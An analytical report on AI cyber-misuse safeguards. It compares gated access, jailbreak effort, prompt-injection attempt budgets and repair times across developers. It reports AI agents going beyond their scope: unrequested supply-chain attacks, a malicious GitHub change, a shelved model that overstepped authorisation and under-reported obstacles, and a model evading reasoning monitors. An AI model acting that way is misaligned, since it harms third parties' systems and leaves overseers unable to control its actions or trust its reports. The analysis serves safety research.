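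OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. It planned to open more of them through Daybreak Blue, a level of access for defensive work. The standard version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes. These are small programs that prove a flaw is real. OpenAI measured how much difference Daybreak Blue makes:

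| Tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attack exercises | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The standard version of Astra completes fewer of these exploits than the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the underlying model is much better at them. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed the same pattern. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completes about 38 times as many as without it, so a stolen account would be very valuable to an attacker. OpenAI gives individual members only standard access unless they turn on stronger account security. Much is still blocked even with Daybreak Blue, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced hacking.

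OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter set of limits, which OpenAI switches on for accounts that look risky. These accounts lose most dual-use help with hacking. In principle, this lets OpenAI keep a narrower safety margin for everyone else, although it depends on identifying the right accounts. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that appear unrelated to security.

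### GPT-6.1 Astra fails where its predecessor passed

OpenAI tests whether a model does only what its user has authorised, and GPT-6 Astra did well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

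Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the new model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay at the time, but OpenAI dropped that version and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well GPT-6.1 Astra kept to its scope and authorisation, and with how it told users about the work it had done.

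The failure concerned the model's own conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about safeguards against misuse. But it is a clear argument against approving a model because its predecessor was approved. The two models belonged to the same line and came only weeks apart, and a quick comparison of their abilities would not have revealed the problem. The European Code of Practice also considers known differences in models' tendencies, but OpenAI knew of this difference only because it had tested for it.

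A good result from a smaller model in the same family would also have been misleading. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about obstacles. These are close to the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models leave out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra when they describe their work. This resembles the second complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model. The GPT-6.2 models may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't check this without that model's results.

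The new models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI says it responded by adjusting what the models refuse, according to passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The models had also become better at hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had to compensate for both changes with stricter limits, so the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. At launch, it planned to reduce refusals only for Daybreak Red, a smaller group with separate approval.

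### Gemini 4 Argon starts with defenders

Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and released it first to trusted cyber defenders, according to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (2026). These defenders get access through Google's Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* explains that Google vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams and forbids partners to share or resell it. Google planned to give access next to paid API users and AI Ultra subscribers, but set no date.

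Tulsee Doshi, who leads product for the Gemini models, gave two reasons for this order, quoted in Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. It "gives us more confidence", and it gets a model with strong defensive skills to defenders as soon as possible. The second reason is more convincing because defenders can begin patching at once, and this benefit doesn't depend on what Google learns. It is less clear how much confidence Google gains about public release, because its partners are not trying to get past the safeguards.

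Google was still working on those safeguards when it announced the model. Before releasing the model more widely, Google wanted to focus on preventing misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and on monitoring that can stop the model while it works. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary review of advanced models.

Google trained Argon for defence and says the model can find, validate and patch critical flaws by itself. Attackers can use the same skills, so this training does not make Argon safe for the public. The "fix this code" dispute over Fable 5 arose from the same problem. Google's published tests of probes against hacking used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older model.

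### The three developers compared

All three developers restricted access first, but for different lengths of time. Anthropic waited nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, while OpenAI planned to wait only days with Astra. Only Anthropic chose a weaker model in advance to test safeguards for a stronger one.

| Developer and model | Weaker model first | Restricted access first | Functions blocked for the public |
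|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Yes, as an announced trial on Opus 4.7, followed by Opus 4.8 | Yes, Mythos Preview for selected organisations | Risky hacking requests and, at launch, most biology, with a fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | In effect, through a series of High models from February 2026 | Yes, for a few days, with longer limits on advanced hacking functions | Exploit writing and large-scale searches for flaws |
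| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | No trial announced | Yes, from 30 September 2026, with no end date at launch | Not announced at launch |

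## Whether safeguards keep pace as models improve

Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both reached the public behind stronger safeguards than their predecessors had. Anthropic and OpenAI will have to manage this again with every new model, and the models are improving quickly. Safeguards could keep pace with them by any of four measures:

- how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak
- how many harmless requests the safeguards block at a given rate of missed attacks
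- how long a developer takes to fix a fault after someone reports it
- how long it takes until a comparable model is available without safeguards

A developer can improve its classifiers and speed up its repairs, but it has little control over when a competitor releases an equally capable model without safeguards. After such a release, the developer's safeguards protect the public much less.

### Expert hours per universal jailbreak

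The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most useful record of how much effort experts need to break safeguards. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had attacked. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one leading system to answer forbidden biology questions. Getting such answers from another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in effort.

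Xander Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, also compares topics and developers. His team attacks models for AISI.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One system, on other harmful topics and on biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent systems from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

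The topic matters almost as much as the release date, so the 40-fold gain doesn't apply to safeguards in general. AISI also doesn't name the two systems, which were released six months apart. If they came from different companies, part of the gain may reflect a more careful developer rather than progress over time.

Biology is easier to defend than most topics because dangerous biology has fewer harmless uses, as AISI points out, and some developers have built extra monitoring for it alone. Hacking has many harmless uses. The ten-minute figure in the table covers harmful topics outside biology in general, so it's only a rough guide to how hacking safeguards performed in 2025.

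Later results on hacking are hard to compare with these. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before that model's launch. Some took only hours, but the testers had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack. On Fable 5, AISI's testers got some steps of an attack after about two days and were still working when Anthropic released the model. Hacking safeguards probably improved between the two models, but the testers' access and tasks were too different to show by how much.

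The testers are also improving. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. If better methods let testers work twice as fast, a safeguard that takes them five hours to break is twice as strong as one that took five hours before, but it is no safer against an attacker who has the same methods. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As more of the search for jailbreaks becomes automatic, hours of human work will be a less accurate measure of the resources an attack requires.

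### Why effort and capability can't be divided

AISI measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI can't yet tell whether they are outliers or the start of a faster trend.

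It is tempting to compare this growth with the growth in jailbreaking effort. In six months, a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies task length by

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4.

Jailbreaking effort rose 40-fold in the same length of time. Dividing this by the 2.4-fold rise in capability gives about 17, so safeguards appear to have gained on capability by that factor. But if an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak both the older and the newer system on topics outside biology, the same division would give 1/2.4, or about 0.4, and safeguards would appear to be falling well behind.

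The calculation also compares biology safeguards on two unnamed systems with hacking skills across a series of the most capable models. Even with perfect data, the units would be a problem, because nobody knows how many more hours of jailbreaking would offset a doubling in the length of hacking task that a model can do. An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, and can then reuse it until the developer blocks it and pass it on to others, while extra capability helps the attacker every time they use the model.

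The capability series has also reached the limit of what its tasks can measure. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. The earlier trend is more reliable, since the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

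A fairer comparison would have the same testers use their best current methods to attack the safeguards against hacking on successive models, then measure how much more an attacker could do with each jailbroken model. AISI has the staff for this, and developers already give it early access.

### Does robustness grow with the model?

AISI found only a weak link between a model's scientific ability and its resistance to attacks. When Davies began this work, people thought that smarter models might simply understand when someone was trying to misuse them. To check this, AISI used results from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, comparing each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well the model resisted a selection of the contest's attacks. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. Davies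 sees a slight positive trend in the data, but one far smaller than the 40-fold gain. He attributes that gain to investment in classifiers and safety training.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A company that trains better models may also spend more on safeguards, which could explain even the slight trend. A controlled experiment would train models of several sizes in the same way and attack them all equally hard. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with classifiers, and the larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false positives. So extra capability seems to help much more when it goes into the classifier than when it only makes the guarded model smarter.

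Improving a model without improving its safeguards can even make an attack easier. AISI gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. This is a particular risk for a developer that tunes a small classifier on one model and then uses it to guard a stronger one. Testing on the first model would not have revealed the problem if that model couldn't understand the code either.

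Attackers can also spend more computing power on more attempts. For one of its tests, OpenAI gives attackers a budget of n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the model would withstand the whole budget with probability

(1 − p)^n.

*Prompt injection* attacks, for example, hide instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent. OpenAI reports that the average share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. By the formula, an attacker previously needed 18 attempts for an even chance of success and now needs about 330. This is a real improvement, but making 18 times as many attempts cancels it out. Attackers who learn from each failure need fewer attempts. A developer can limit n by banning accounts after repeated blocks, which may be easier than reducing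 p further.

More computing power also makes a successful jailbreak more useful. In simulated network attacks, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in its trend estimates, and thought the models would probably still improve with more. Recent models benefited most from the larger limit. An attacker with more money can therefore get more out of a jailbroken model, and this advantage is likely to be larger on the stronger model than on the one used for the trial.

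### False positives and repair times

Fewer false positives show progress only if the safeguards don't miss more attacks as a result. OpenAI's biology tests come closest to reporting both measures across a series of models. Astra mishandled a smaller share of severe requests than GPT-5.5 and also refused a smaller share of harmless ones. OpenAI could not have improved both rates just by making the model stricter or more lenient, so the model must have become better at telling the requests apart. However, these tests cover only the model's own refusals. SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it caught more dangerous requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but also blocked more harmless ones.

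Anthropic's figures can't be combined to show a trend over time, because the company kept changing what it wanted to block and did not publish the rate of missed attacks at each step.

The Amazon report is the best-documented case of how long a repair takes, but it's a single, unusual case. Eighteen days passed between the export controls of 12 June and Anthropic's announcement of the new classifier. Nobody could use Fable 5 in the meantime, and Anthropic needed the government's agreement to bring it back. A repair to a model in normal use might be faster, since it wouldn't need official approval, or slower, since the model wouldn't be offline.

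Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how severe they are. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and a HackerOne programme for people who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. None of these commitments sets a deadline for a fix. If Anthropic published the date of each serious report and each fix, outsiders could check whether fixes were getting faster.

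They need to get faster as models improve. As a rough illustration, assume that the harm an open jailbreak does each day grows in proportion to the length of hacking task the model can complete. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, a repair that takes 18 days today would have to take

18 × 2^(−12/4.7) ≈ 3 days

a year from now to keep the total harm the same. With a doubling time of eight months, it could take about six days. Harm may grow faster or slower than task length, so these numbers show only the direction in which repair times have to move. They also leave out the time before anyone reports a fault. Anthropic's biology classifiers failed to cover contractors for 11 months, and no fast repair team could have helped until somebody noticed.

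### When a comparable model has no safeguards

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI studied the narrower question of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on individual hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

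If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives an early check. It came out on 16 July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview, with its weights due by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the leading US models. The Decoder reports the leading models' average score on ExploitBench.

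| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws, out of 41, where the model could run any code it chose | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind at writing exploits, the skill that had set Mythos Preview apart. On the simulated attack, the gap was narrower than the averages suggest, because Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten. One success in ten gives only a very rough estimate of Kimi K3's true success rate, but if that rate is 10%, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in seven attempts. Repeated attempts are cheap on open-weight models. AISI estimates that a full run costs $46 with GLM-5.2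 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. On a real network, though, failed attempts could alert defenders, which the simulation didn't include.

AISI's hacking tests show that no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by July, which is consistent with both estimates. They don't show whether one had by December, because AISI's list of publications up to 26 October includes no hacking test of an open-weight model after Kimi K3.

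Other companies' closed models caught up much sooner than Anthropic predicted. In tests that AISI published in May, GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in three of ten attempts. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed it. Their developers can still apply safeguards to them, so only the less dangerous half of Anthropic's warning has come true.

Open weights remove that option. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier or retrain it to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have adapted thousands of open-weight text models in this way. AISI's testers rarely had to do either. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals with a small number of repeat attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits.

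A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to unlock. Casper and colleagues describe promising results for biology, but think it's an open question whether this can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering worked well and selectively on open-weight protein models, but that its effects might not survive further training.

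### Actions nobody asked for

Most of the safeguards tested on Opus 4.7 look for people who want to misuse the model. OpenAI says that a model with Astra's hacking skills needs protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

A misuse classifier offers limited help when a model exceeds its instructions. The user's request may be innocent, so there is nothing in it to block. A classifier that reads the model's output may detect an exploit, but exploits are allowed in authorised security work. To catch one aimed at the wrong target, the classifier would need information about which systems the user has permission to test. Vetted defenders also get models with many of these blocks removed, so they have less protection when a model exceeds its instructions.

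This happened to AISI during a hacking evaluation with some safety filters switched off, when an agent submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. In a later post, AISI investigates why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned *supply-chain attack*, an attempt to reach people's systems by tampering with software they rely on.

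On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off, so the result doesn't show how often the public version would do this.

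The difference may also exaggerate how much more willing Astra was to attack. A run counts only if the model tries an attack and succeeds, so

P(completed attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries).

Sol and Astra would produce the reported results if both attempted an attack in 40% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. A weaker model can therefore attempt attacks as often as a stronger one and look much safer because it usually fails. Developers testing a weaker model should count attempted attacks as well as completed ones.

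In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, which was modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra had behaved much better than Sol. Both results can be right, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of situation and still go wrong in another. On 9 September, OpenAI added a clarification to its system card about how this type of test related to Astra's training and to the break-in. It also warned that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI's result, published 19 days later, fits that warning.

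Monitoring a model's reasoning is one way to catch unauthorised actions before they do harm, but OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But if a model misbehaves less often and also hides it better, its developer could see fewer warnings without being able to tell which change caused the drop.

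A case study that AISI published in November shows that a test can overstate a monitor's reliability, depending on how the model attacks during the test. Bug bounties on classifiers have a similar problem, because a good result applies only to attackers like the ones who took part.

### The case for optimism and the case for pessimism

Optimists can point out that safeguards improve when developers invest in them, and that the methods are publicly known. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions. It broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them automatically and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

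| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000, none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000, none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for hacking alone |

Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known type of attack that other developers already defend against. The developers of the two weaker models could therefore close much of the gap without a scientific breakthrough.

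The $14,000 price applies to an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's tools. AISI's experts, who had more skill and better access, did find universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch. FAR.AI also says that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models.

Pessimists can use the same table, because attackers choose which model to attack. The price that matters to them is

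min(cᵢ) over all models i that are capable enough for the job,

where cᵢ is the cost of getting past model i's safeguards. If all four models can help with a particular hacking task, the price is $24, and Anthropic could make Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak without changing it. If only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are capable enough, the price is over $14,000. As more models become capable enough, the minimum can only stay the same or fall, unless the developers of the weakest safeguards improve them. An open-weight model brings it close to zero.

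The pessimists are therefore probably right about any capability that has become common, but the optimists have a good case for the newest ones. AISI similarly argues that safeguards can't prevent all misuse but can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability before attackers can easily use it.

For Mythos-class hacking, the part of this buffer that depends on Fable 5's safeguards began with the model's release on 9 June. It would last two to five months if AISI's lag for open-weight models applied, or until June 2027 if the latest date in Anthropic's forecast is right. Safeguards that hold for that long are worth having if defenders use the time to patch their software, even if experts can eventually break them.
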